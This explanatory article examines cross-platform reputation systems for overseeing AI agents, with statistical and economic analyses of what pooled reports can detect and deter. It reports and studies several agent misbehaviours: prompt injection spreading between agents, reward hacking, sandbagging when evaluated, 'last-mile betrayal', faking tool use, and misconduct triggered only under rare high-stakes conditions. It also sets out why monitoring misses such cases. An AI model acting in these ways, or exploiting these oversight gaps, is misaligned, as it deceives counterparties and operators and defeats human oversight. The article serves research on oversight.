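# Cross-Platform Reputation Systems for Overseeing AI Agents

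## What a cross-platform reputation system for AI agents is

A cross-platform reputation system for AI agents collects reports on an agent's behaviour from separate parties that have dealt with it, and makes the combined record available to others who might deal with it. An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions, such as buying things, writing code or sending messages. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and can change or replace it. A counterparty is anyone the agent deals with, whether a shop, a website, a private person or another agent. Researchers have proposed such systems as a form of oversight because many counterparties together might notice a bad agent that each would miss alone.

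Suppose a purchasing agent places forty orders with each of fifty businesses on behalf of its operator. In three of the forty orders at each business, the agent makes a small false claim, such as requesting a refund for a box that did arrive or quoting a price that a rival never offered. A supplier who noticed would probably attribute three such orders to a glitch or a confused customer, and would usually be right. But there are 150 of these orders across the fifty businesses, all in the buyer's favour, and each supplier can see only its own three.

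*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian industry department, gives an example of the problem from computer security. Instructions hidden in a web post take over an agent that reads it, and the agent passes them on to agents at other organisations. Each organisation sees only "a small local anomaly", such as an unexpected call to an outside service or an oddly worded action by someone else's agent.

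Each supplier has single-site oversight, meaning it can monitor only its own dealings with the agent. This is enough for gross misconduct, such as unpaid invoices, where the supplier can close the account without outside help. Single-site oversight fails when each site has little evidence or the harm appears elsewhere. Suppliers also cannot easily compare their records. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that the login tokens a website uses to recognise an agent work only on that website, so nobody can use them to link the agent's activity across counterparties. IP addresses are a poor substitute because they can change and several users can share one.

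The operator isn't necessarily better placed to notice problems, even though every dealing passes through its own agent. Chan and colleagues note that if agent A hands infectious code to agent B, whoever deployed A will not observe what happens to B. An operator also has little reason to look for irregularities that save it money. Developers' monitoring has gaps too. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, an exercise that the evaluation group METR published in October, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several in how OpenAI had monitored its own internal agents up to July.

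### From report to decision

Before anyone can combine the fifty suppliers' reports, the suppliers have to know that they are all describing the same agent, so the process starts with an identifier. Chan and colleagues propose an agent ID, which is at minimum a unique identifier for one running instance of an agent and might also include certificates or a link to its operator. One use they give is spotting incidents in which a single agent harms several counterparties.

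After dealing with an agent, the counterparty files a report, which can be as crude as a thumbs-up. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a fuller report that covers whether the agent finished the task, what resources it used, whether it kept to deadlines and constraints, and how whoever assigned the work rated the quality of the result.

Some reports will be false, so reports need checking. A competitor may invent complaints, or an operator may open a hundred accounts and praise its own agent from all of them. Using many identities that look independent in this way is called a Sybil attack. In the purchasing case, a signed delivery slip settles whether the box arrived. The invented rival price is harder to check because the supplier cannot see the rival's books, though the rival could confirm or deny the price if the system also takes its reports. Where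 direct inspection is impossible, *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests outside auditors or cryptographic proofs, and it puts verification before any change to an agent's reputation. A system can also track how reliable reporters are. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), an agent's complaint carries more weight if its earlier complaints turned out to be valid.

In the next step, aggregation, a score provider (the body or protocol that collects the reports) merges those about the same agent. It may keep them on a central server, or each party may keep its own and answer questions from others. The stored reports are the agent's record, and a number or grade computed from them is its score. The distinction matters because the score leaves out most of what a suspicious reader would want from the record.

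Then the next supplier looks the agent up and decides whether to deal with it. That decision depends on the situation as well as the score. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, uses the example of a worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. A person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire, even though they trust the rope no more than before. Similarly, a supplier might accept an agent with a middling score for a box of pencils but refuse it a year's contract. The supplier can also accept an agent with restrictions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes caps on transaction value and compulsory oversight for agents with low standing, which are lifted as their standing improves.

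Parts of a cross-platform reputation system already exist as software. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard whose contracts have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) describes its separate registries for identities, feedback and independent validation of work.

### The simplest score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, supplied a scoring rule that needs nothing beyond two counts:

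score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Eight good reports and two bad ones give 9/12, or 0.75. An agent with no reports at all gets 1/2.

The score is an estimate of the probability that the next dealing will go well. The extra 1 and 2 come from treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any report arrives. Updating on the reports gives a beta distribution with parameters good + 1 and bad + 1, whose mean is the formula above. In effect, every newcomer starts with one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. These affect the score a lot at first (a single real good report lifts it only to 2/3) but hardly at all after a few hundred dealings.

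Pooling reports from different sources means adding up the good ones and the bad ones separately. In the purchasing case, one supplier with 37 good orders and 3 bad computes a score of 38/42, or about 0.90. All fifty suppliers together have 1,850 good orders and 150 bad, which gives 1,851/2,002, or about 0.92. Pooling makes the agent look slightly better. It also makes the estimate more certain, reducing its standard deviation from about 4.5 percentage points to about 0.6. All 150 lapses favour the buyer, which ought to alarm the suppliers, but this pattern has no effect on the score. They would have to read the record to find it.

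Jøsang and Ismail also allow reports on expensive transactions to weigh more than reports on cheap ones, so that an agent cannot offset one large fraud with many trivial successes. Old reports can fade as well. Each new report multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a factor between 0 and 1; at 0.9, a report followed by ten newer ones keeps about a third of its original weight. Fading is appealing for AI agents because an operator can change an agent's configuration (the model, instructions, tools and memory that together determine how it behaves) without changing its name. But fading also reduces the effect of past misconduct on an agent's reputation. Adding reports together is valid only if they are independent, an assumption that a Sybil attack deliberately violates.

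### Detection and deterrence

A reputation system might help with bad agents through detection, which informs the next counterparty, or through deterrence, which makes the consequences of misconduct severe enough to prevent it. Discussions of reputation often conflate detection and deterrence, which depend on different assumptions.

Detection works only if past conduct predicts future conduct. The agent and its operator don't have to care about the score, as long as the party reading it does. If the purchasing agent keeps claiming false refunds at the same rate, a fifty-first supplier who reads its record can refuse its orders or ask for proof with every claim.

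Deterrence works only if somebody foresees the loss and can act differently because of it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between the future income from a good reputation and the immediate gain from cheating. Who weighs the two is less clear with an AI agent than with a human trader. Reid and colleagues observe that an agent that breaks an organisation's standards of conduct faces no real consequences itself. The pressure would then have to work through the operator, who loses business when the score drops and can rewrite the instructions or switch to another model. That seems plausible for faults the operator knows about, and more so for those it chose. If nobody chose a fault and nobody has yet noticed it, the threat of a lower score can at most make operators test more carefully beforehand.

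A seller can also build up a good score and then sacrifice it to defraud a buyer. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales first. The buyer grew suspicious and the sale fell through at the last moment, but the ratings had given no warning of the fraud.

### Misaligned agents and poor ones

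A low-quality agent fails at its task because it lacks skill or consistency, whereas a misaligned agent pursues something other than what the people it works for intended, and may do so very competently. Misalignment need not involve a hidden agenda. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says that most current agents arguably have none, and points to reward hacking as the more ordinary problem, in which a system exploits a loophole in its designers' measure of success and scores well while defeating their purpose.

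The false refund claim could come from a failure of reliability or of alignment. The agent may have misread a delivery notice, or its training may have rewarded low costs and it learned that refund claims reduced them, though nobody had told it to lie. The supplier files the same report in either case. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero define reputation as a proxy for an agent's "latent reliability and alignment", which combines both properties in a single signal.

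A record is much better suited to measuring the first property. A clumsy agent makes mistakes wherever the work is hard, regardless of who is watching or how much is at stake, so its mistakes accumulate in the record and its next hundred dealings look like its last hundred. A misaligned agent, however, may behave well for a long time. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. Counting its earlier successes would not help anyone predict this. An agent could plausibly adjust its behaviour to the occasion. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites experiments in which leading language models recognised that they were being evaluated, or deliberately underperformed.

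Another gap arises because counterparties report what hurts them. If the purchasing agent were misaligned in the opposite direction and overpaid all fifty suppliers with its operator's money, they would give it excellent reports even though it was betraying its operator. Conversely, an agent that faithfully carries out a dishonest operator's orders will collect a terrible record without being misaligned or incompetent. A supplier deciding whether to accept an order may not care whether a bad record comes from misalignment, incompetence or a dishonest operator. Anyone trying to fix the problem needs to know, because replacing the model won't stop a dishonest operator.

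### Precedents and proposals

Shared records of conduct are much older than AI agents. Credit bureaus gather borrowers' repayment histories from many lenders and supply them to the next lender. Seller ratings, such as those on eBay, let buyers rate past sales for later buyers to see. IP blocklists list internet addresses that have sent spam or launched attacks, so that mail servers and firewalls can refuse their traffic. Seller ratings usually stay inside one marketplace. Chan and colleagues note that a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google, and they think an agent developer might similarly keep its reputation system closed to favour its own agents.

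*Infrastructure for AI Agents* says little about reputation by name beyond that remark. Chan and colleagues cover the broader set of technical systems and shared protocols outside an agent that shape how it interacts with the world, and some of these could be components of a reputation system. Besides agent IDs, they propose incident reporting, in which counterparties, including other agents, report harmful events and someone filters out the spurious reports. They think this would be particularly useful for agents that run on their users' own machines, where no intermediary can monitor them.

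In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind worry that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents, with no single system to test. They propose four layers of defence: the design of the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Reputation is one of ten components in the market layer. Agents that breach trust should lose access quickly and automatically, through revoked credentials, frozen assets and a flag on their whole transaction history. For high-consequence tasks, an agent would also put up a stake, a deposit that it forfeits if an independent overseer confirms malice or negligence.

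They do not expect any one measure to be enough, and the layers help each other only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Their requirement that the reputation system be manipulation-proof is more a goal than a design. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes making reputation a "first-class control mechanism" for agents that write and review software. Its open problems include the cold start, which is the problem of how to judge an agent that has no record.

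Reid and colleagues list reputation mechanisms among the preventive controls against agents that bargain in bad faith, but say these mechanisms depend on persistent identity, because an agent with a bad history can otherwise return under a new one. Under the Beta rule, an agent with two good reports and eight bad ones would double its score, from 0.25 to 0.5, by changing its name. Some researchers doubt that agents have any identity stable enough for this purpose. Reid and colleagues add that on the open internet, where no authority can compel anyone to take part, a reputation system must resist Sybil attacks and actively encourage negative reports. As of August 2026, they knew of no deployed system that did either, and they thought building one would take an agreement across platforms that no single operator has the standing to bring about.

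## Statistical theory: what pooled reports can detect

### The gain from pooling

Suppose an agent commits a violation in one job out of every 2,000, at random, and a typical counterparty gives it 100 jobs. Each job has a 1,999 in 2,000 chance of being clean, so the chance that all 100 are clean is (1,999/2,000)^100, or 95.1%. The counterparty therefore has only a 4.9% chance of meeting any violation at all. Fifty such counterparties give the agent 5,000 jobs between them, and the chance that at least one of them meets a violation is

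1 − (1,999/2,000)^5,000 = 91.8%

The gain comes entirely from the number of jobs, not from anyone in the pool becoming more observant. One very large marketplace with 5,000 jobs of its own would do just as well without sharing anything.

The 91.8% figure holds only if counterparties notice and report every violation. If they report one in ten, there is one reported violation per 20,000 jobs, and the pooled chance falls to 22.1%. Data on medicines suggest that one in ten is a reasonable guess. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that only 5–10% of adverse drug reactions get reported. Severe reactions can also go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which 4% of the episodes were reported to the national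 monitoring programme. It would help if an agent's counterparties had their software file reports automatically, but this would work only for violations the software can detect.

The rate of 1 in 2,000 is invented, though some real misbehaviour is about that common. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking", or using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It did so in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 2,800. More serious misconduct seems to be rarer. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate testing, and none at the highest level in tens of millions of runs. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs,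 although the count will be too low if the monitor misses cases. At one violation in 10,000 jobs, with one in ten reported, the fifty pooled sites have a 4.9% chance of receiving any report, which is no better than the single site at the start.

### False reports and base rates

Honest agents attract complaints too, because parcels go missing and customers misread invoices. Suppose such mistakes produce one false report per 5,000 jobs for every agent. (Deliberately false ratings are a problem of incentives, which belongs with the economic theory.) Over 5,000 jobs, an honest agent would then receive 1 report on average. The bad agent would receive 3.5 on average, with 2.5 from real violations, if counterparties report them all, and 1 from a mistake.

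When many independent jobs each have a small chance of producing a report, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m, the probability of exactly k reports is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Suppose the score provider flags any agent with four or more reports. The chance of a flag is 1 minus the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 reports:

honest agent: 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.167) = 1.9%

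bad agent: 1 − e^(−3.5) × (1 + 3.5 + 6.125 + 7.146) = 46%

A rule that catches nearly half of the bad agents and accuses fewer than one honest agent in fifty sounds respectable. But how often a flag is right also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all agents that are bad. If 1% are bad, a population of 10,000 contains 100 bad agents and 9,900 honest ones. The rule flags 46 of the bad and 188 of the honest. Bayes' theorem expresses the same count in probabilities:

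P(bad, given a flag) = (0.01 × 0.463) / (0.01 × 0.463 + 0.99 × 0.019) = 0.20

So about one flag in five is right. A stricter threshold makes flags more reliable but misses more bad agents:

| Reports needed for a flag | Bad agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 8.0% | 8% |
| 4 | 46% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5 | 27% | 0.4% | 43% |
| 6 | 14% | 0.06% | 71% |

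Under-reporting weakens detection far more here than in the first calculation. If counterparties report one violation in ten, the bad agent receives an average of only 1.25 reports, compared with 1 for the honest agent. The four-report rule then catches 3.8% of bad agents, and about one flag in fifty is correct.

More data helps if the reports are good. With 200 sites and 20,000 jobs, and every violation reported, the honest agent would receive 4 reports on average and the bad one 14. Flagging agents with 12 or more reports would catch 74% of bad agents, and about nine in ten flags would be correct.

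These figures probably make the system look better than it is, because they assume that all honest agents receive false reports at the same rate. Customers complain more in some trades than in others. If agents' false-report rates follow an exponential distribution with the same average, the four-report rule flags 6.3% of honest agents instead of 1.9%.

Vaccine monitoring provides a real example of a similar excess risk. Some toddlers have fever-related seizures whichever vaccine they receive, so a single seizure cannot show that a vaccine caused it. The *VSD MMRV Safety Study*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compared 83,107 children who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox with 376,354 who received the same protection in two injections at one visit. Seizures 7 to 10 days later occurred at a rate of 8.5 per 10,000 children in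 the first group and 4.2 per 10,000 in the second, or about one extra seizure for every 2,300 children given the combined vaccine. The first group had about 71 seizures where about 35 would have been expected anyway, a difference that a single clinic could not have detected.

CDC's *MMRV Vaccine and Febrile Seizures* explains that several managed care organisations supplied computerised information on both vaccinations and health outcomes, so the vaccine researchers did not depend on anyone deciding to complain. The researchers also checked patients' charts, which confirmed about 90% of the seizures found by computer. An agent registry could likewise use a fairly low threshold if it treated a flag as a reason to review the agent's file. If a flag led straight to exclusion, four out of five agents excluded under the four-report rule would be innocent.

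### Many agents, checked all the time

If an honest agent draws an average of one report per 5,000 jobs, four reports are suspicious after 5,000 jobs but not after 20,000. A score provider therefore needs to know how many jobs an agent has done, including those that drew no reports, because a registry that stores only complaints will end up flagging its busiest agents.

Even when the threshold is adjusted for volume, repeated checking raises the false-alarm rate. A provider that takes a rule designed for one check of 5,000 jobs and applies it after every job gives the agent thousands of chances to cross the threshold by bad luck. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that ordinary significance tests need a sample size fixed in advance, and recommends e-values, which remain valid under continuous monitoring.

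An e-value works like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the agent's honesty. At the rates above, each report multiplies the money by 3.5, the ratio of the two report rates (0.0007/0.0002), and each job without a report shrinks it by about 0.05%. If the agent is honest, the chance that the total ever reaches $100 is at most 1%, however often anyone checks. After 5,000 jobs, the gambler has $43 if there were five reports and $151 if there were six, so a provider using a $100 threshold would wait for the sixth report, while the one-off rule needed only four.

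Checking thousands of agents, like checking one agent thousands of times, can produce many false findings. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, where they used language models to search other models for patterns of behaviour. Between 40% and 95% of the patterns found by existing search methods were false. Adding a filter based on e-values reduced this to around their 10% target, but the searches then found on average 36% fewer true patterns for the same number of queries. Score providers who filter out false findings should also expect to miss some true ones, though the loss may be larger or smaller.

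### Low quality is easier to measure

For an agent that is merely poor at its work, the question is usually whether its failure rate exceeds some accepted level. Suppose 2% of jobs fail in a certain trade and this benchmark is well established. How many jobs does it take to tell that an agent fails in 3%? The standard formula for the number of jobs is

n = [1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97)]² / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,750

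The square roots measure how much the failure rate fluctuates by chance in each case. The factor 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A single site with 100 jobs is far too small for this test, because the difference would be only three failures instead of two, but eighteen such sites together have enough jobs.

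Pooling matters less as the agent gets worse. An agent that fails in 10% of its jobs can be detected after about 45 jobs, so most suppliers would find out on their own. Finer comparisons require more jobs. If the benchmark is another agent's record instead of a known rate, each agent needs about 3,800. The test also assumes that the agent's jobs are as hard as those behind the benchmark. A specialist that takes on work others refuse could easily have a 3% failure rate and still be the better choice.

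For the violations discussed earlier, the same formula gives roughly 10,000 jobs if counterparties report every violation and 670,000 if they report one in ten. A reputation system could therefore become a good guide to quality long before it provides reliable evidence about misalignment.

### Estimating rare misbehaviour from deployment data

Developers have started to measure rare misbehaviour directly, with far better data than a score provider is likely to get. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they graded its actual traffic in the same way. In total, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

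Across 60 comparisons, the developer's forecasts agreed well with the actual rates (a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, where the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 replies was too low by a factor of 21. The developer attributed most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Estimates from scattered complaints should have wide error bars, since even a developer that can read complete transcripts, including the model's reasoning, can be wrong by that much.

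*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives a rule for interpreting the absence of a behaviour from a sample. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. In general, n clean jobs rule out, with 95% confidence, only violation rates above about 3/n. An agent with 5,000 clean jobs may therefore still commit one violation per 2,000 jobs. Excluding that rate would take about 6,000 clean jobs, or 60,000 if counterparties report only one violation in ten.

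Other methods try to overcome this limit without waiting for more data. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces a given bad behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and used the trend to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) instead estimates how likely a bad output is for one fixed input. It uses importance sampling, which draws outputs from a distribution where bad ones are more common and then corrects for the distortion.

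These techniques need repeated access to the model, which a supplier dealing with someone else's agent doesn't have. They also study the model under test conditions, while counterparties deal with the agent as its operator has set it up. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent at the scale of public use. This is a reason to keep collecting field reports even if developers' estimates improve.

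### Misbehaviour that waits for its occasion

The calculations so far treat violations as random, but an agent that misbehaves only under rare, high-stakes conditions produces no violations until those conditions occur. Suppose an agent handles routine orders faultlessly but diverts any single transfer over $1 million, and such transfers make up one job in 10,000. After 5,000 jobs, there is a 39% chance that the pool includes at least one such transfer. In the other 61% of cases, the record contains no violations and is indistinguishable from an honest agent's.

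Pooling can still protect the second victim if the first one notices and reports in time, but it cannot protect the first. It therefore protects no one if the condition will arise only once, such as control over a particular power grid during a particular emergency.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, since aHypothetical catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling more heavily from situations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate to account for this. Neither this approach nor a larger sample would help much with conditions that have no counterpart in past traffic.

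A record could at least state the conditions under which the agent earned it. Given a record of "5,000 clean jobs, of which 20 involved more than $1 million", a careful reader would rely on the 20. Twenty clean jobs rule out only violation rates above about 14%, so the agent could still be dangerous. But the reader would know how little evidence there is, which they couldn't learn from a score of 0.99.

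### Ratings and event data

Pooled ratings made the purchasing agent, with its three false claims per supplier, look slightly better. Pooling the events instead would expose it. Honest mistakes should favour the buyer about half the time, so the chance that all three do is 1 in 8, which is too high for a single supplier to infer much. If two suppliers pool their records, they have six mistakes, and the chance that all six favour the buyer is 1 in 64. With ten suppliers and thirty mistakes, it is about one in a billion.

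An agent can commit fraud without giving any counterparty a reason to complain. If it pledges the same warehouse stock as security to five lenders and pays each of them on time, it can earn five excellent ratings, and only someone who can match the five pledges can detect the fraud. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a comparable problem within a single agent's work, where each step can look acceptable although nobody would approve the whole sequence. OpenAI added monitoring of entire trajectories after its internal use of a long-horizon model exposed failures that testing had missed.

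Ratings also depend on what users notice. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models review ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, so dissatisfaction does help identify breaches. But some of the problems the models found appeared to be imperceptible to users, who were therefore unlikely to have reported them.

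The closest thing to a test of pooled event data against single-site oversight comes from banking. In *Project Hertha*, the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England simulated 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions, with 1% of accounts involved in money laundering. Every method had to flag the same share of accounts, so catching more illicit accounts also meant fewer false alarms. Banks that watched only their own customers found 44% of the illicit accounts. When they also used risk scores computed from payments across all banks, they found 49%. For laundering schemes absent from the training data, the figures were 33% and 41%.

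These modest gains came from synthetic data in which experts had designed the crimes. Pooling helped most with schemes spread over many accounts at many banks. An earlier simulation, BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023), reported larger benefits. Most machine-learning models trained on past cases produced about 40% fewer false alarms than a single bank's fixed rules when each institution worked alone, and about 75% fewer when they used payment data from across the country.

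Hertha also gives suppliers a reason not to rely entirely on a registry. Banks that relied entirely on the network score did worse than banks that ignored it, because the payment system has data on transactions but much less on the customer. Banks did best when they fed the score into their own models and used past investigations to learn where it was useful. The network's models also needed confirmed past cases, without which they found 6% of illicit accounts instead of 39%. A new registry of AI agents would start with few confirmed cases of misalignment to learn from.

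### Old versions and other kinds of work

This analysis assumes that the agent behind a record stays the same, but operators update their agents often. Suppose an agent handles 5,000 jobs in three months and its operator switches to a new model every month. Each version then leaves a record of about 1,670 jobs. Even with perfect reporting, the chance that a record includes at least one violation falls from 91.8% for all 5,000 jobs to 57% for a single version. Pooling reports from many agents that run on the same model could make up for some of the lost jobs, if it makes sense to attach a record to a model.

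Carrying old reports forward is risky because updates change behaviour. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked. Rates also drifted within a single deployment, while the model name stayed the same, often by more than they changed between neighbouring releases. Changes to the system's instructions may explain part of that drift.

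A record may also transfer badly between tasks. Sheahan and Carroll used old public chat conversations to predict how often recent models misbehave in actual use. The predictions were reasonable for ordinary conversation, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. An agent's good behavior in customer chat may therefore be weak evidence of its honesty when it edits a company's accounts.

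*AgentReputation* deals with this by giving each agent a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. A card records success rates, how recent the evidence is, and how strictly each result was verified. The framework ranks automated code analysis as the weakest form of verification, running tests as stronger, and adversarial review by human experts as the strongest. Stronger evidence counts for more within a card.

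The paper's example is a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, checked by automated tests, and 10 security jobs checked only by scanners. The other has completed 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, all reviewed by experts. A single combined score would probably favour the first agent. *AgentReputation* ignores the debugging records and either selects the second agent or requires a larger deposit from the first to compensate for the limited evidence.

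That seems the right choice, but thirty audits are also weak evidence. A success rate of 85% over 30 jobs is consistent with a true rate from about 68% to 94%. Dividing records into cards makes every sample smaller. If 5,000 jobs are spread evenly over ten types of work, each card has 500, which is too few for the 1,750-job quality test and gives each card a 22.1% chance of containing at least one violation. *AgentReputation* is a conceptual proposal without experiments, and it leaves open how to measure the strength of a verification method. Without such a measure, a score provider has no principled way to decide how many scanner results should count as much as one expert review.

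## Economic theory: deterrence, newcomers and cheap identities

A record that catches few violations can still prevent some if whoever controls the agent would lose more from a bad record than they would gain from cheating. Economists have studied this tradeoff since the early 1980s, mostly as it applies to firms.

### Why anyone protects a reputation

Some of the earliest models were about price wars. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a shop. Fighting the rival on price would cost the chain more in that town than sharing the market. In the twentieth town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain shares the market. The nineteenth rival can foresee this, so it knows that a price war in its town would not deter the twentieth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so by this logic a reputation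 for toughness is worthless.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) showed that the argument fails if rivals see even a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then gains by fighting early on, because giving way once would reveal that it doesn't enjoy them. It stops fighting only when few towns remain.

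Honesty can work in the same way. If customers think a few agents are incorruptible, the operator of a corruptible one has a reason to imitate them. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) sets a limit on how long this takes to pay off. Suppose customers start with a 1% belief that an agent is incorruptible, and pay full price only if they think honest service is at least 90% likely. Each time they think it is less likely than that and the agent serves them honestly, Bayes' theorem multiplies their belief by more than 1/0.9. Since the belief cannot exceed 100%, this can happen at most 43 times. A patient operator will accept up to 43 badly paid jobs to get full price for the rest.

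That argument requires customers to see exactly what the agent did. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when the evidence is noisy, such reputations eventually disappear. After thousands of good reports, one bad report looks like bad luck, so the operator can cheat now and then with almost no damage to its reputation. But occasional cheating changes the average outcome, and in the long run customers learn what kind of agent they are dealing with. By then, the reputation may have been profitable for years. The proof also assumes that the agent's character is fixed. If operators can swap models at any time, customers never become certain of that character, and operators continue to have a reason to reassure them.

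### When cheating pays

These theorems mostly concern very patient players, and they don't tell a supplier how large a temptation a given record can withstand. A simple calculation gives a better idea. Take an agent that earns its operator 100 a month, where the operator values income a month away at 98% of income today. If the agent cheats, it has to return under a new name and earn nothing for six months while it rebuilds its record. The operator loses

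100 × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + 0.98³ + 0.98⁴ + 0.98⁵) = 100 × (1 − 0.98⁶) / (1 − 0.98) ≈ 571

Cheating pays once the take exceeds 571 plus any re-entry fees and any stake that the operator forfeits. The loss depends heavily on how long rebuilding takes:

| Months without income | Loss to the operator |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 6 | 571 |
| 12 | 1,076 |
| 24 | 1,921 |
| All future months | 5,000 |

A permanent ban would therefore deter frauds almost nine times as large as those a six-month setback deters. These figures assume that someone reports the fraud and that the operator plans to stay in business. If counterparties report only one fraud in ten, the expected loss from a single fraud falls from 571 to about 57, and the deterrent effect of a stake also falls by nine-tenths. An operator that planned to retire the agent in two months anyway would lose at most 198.

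The agent's income is fixed in this calculation, but in practice a better reputation brings in more business. *Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, models this effect. An agent's reputation has a level, which is how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much recent evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine demand, the value of the business customers entrust to the agent in each period. In the numerical version, demand is the square root of the product of level and maturity. An agent with a level of 0.9 therefore attracts a demand of 0.3 if its maturity is 0.1, and 0.9 if its maturity is 0.9.

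In each period the agent (which the model does not separate from whoever controls it) chooses between honest service and a one-off fraud. Honest service earns a fee on the business it handles, less the cost of doing good work and of keeping a stake tied up. Fraud lets it keep a share of the money in its hands, but it forfeits the stake, pays a reset cost and starts again from a poor position. It cheats if

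take − stake − reset cost + future value after a restart

is greater than

fee − cost of good work − cost of the tied-up stake + future value with the reputation intact

A better reputation raises both totals. It promises more fees in future, which discourages fraud, but it also puts more of other people's money in the agent's hands today. If there is no stake and reputations change very slowly, the second effect is stronger, so that temptation grows with reputation, whenever

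share of business that the agent can steal > fee rate / (1 − discount factor)

The right-hand side is the value of collecting the fee every period for ever. In most of their numerical examples, Gatta and colleagues let the agent steal 70% of the business it handles or earn a 6% fee on it. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, honest service on one unit of business is worth 0.06/0.1, or 0.60, while stealing yields 0.70. Each extra unit of business therefore adds 0.10 to the gain from fraud, and only the fixed reset cost of 0.05 deters the agent. Under the formula, agents stay honest until their business exceeds about 45% of the maximum volume, and then they cheat. With a discount factor of 0.95, honest service is worth 1.20 per unit, so the agent becomes more reliable as its business grows.

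When reputations change this slowly, an agent that cheats hardly ever recovers. The busiest agents in the first case cheat anyway, because they gain more from one period of cheating than they would ever earn honestly. A customer who always picked the agent with the best score would pick the one with the strongest motive to defraud them.

The penalty is also weaker if misconduct only lowers the agent's score. Under the Beta rule, an agent with 500 good reports drops from 0.998 to 0.996 after one fraud, which few customers would notice. Gatta and colleagues compared forcing the agent to restart with letting it continue under its old name and a damaged score, and found that fraud was generally profitable in fewer situations with the forced restart. A score provider would therefore do better to void the record after a proven fraud than to count the fraud as one more bad rating.

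### What a stake adds

Reputation and stakes are more useful together than either is alone. Suppose the earlier agent with a discount factor of 0.9 loses 3% per period on tied-up capital. If it cared nothing for the future, keeping it honest would take a stake of about 61% of the business it handles, which would put many honest operators out of business. If it also stands to lose a reputation that is very slow to rebuild, a stake of about 8% is enough.

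Stakes have a drawback even when they prevent fraud. In the model, a larger stake makes each unit of business less profitable, so honest agents put less effort into quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents fraud. If capital is expensive enough, a larger stake can even increase the busiest agents' temptation to cheat, although under the model's assumptions it never makes an honest agent start cheating. A high rating also reduces effort, because the agent has little left to gain from improving it, while a longer record makes effort more worthwhile.

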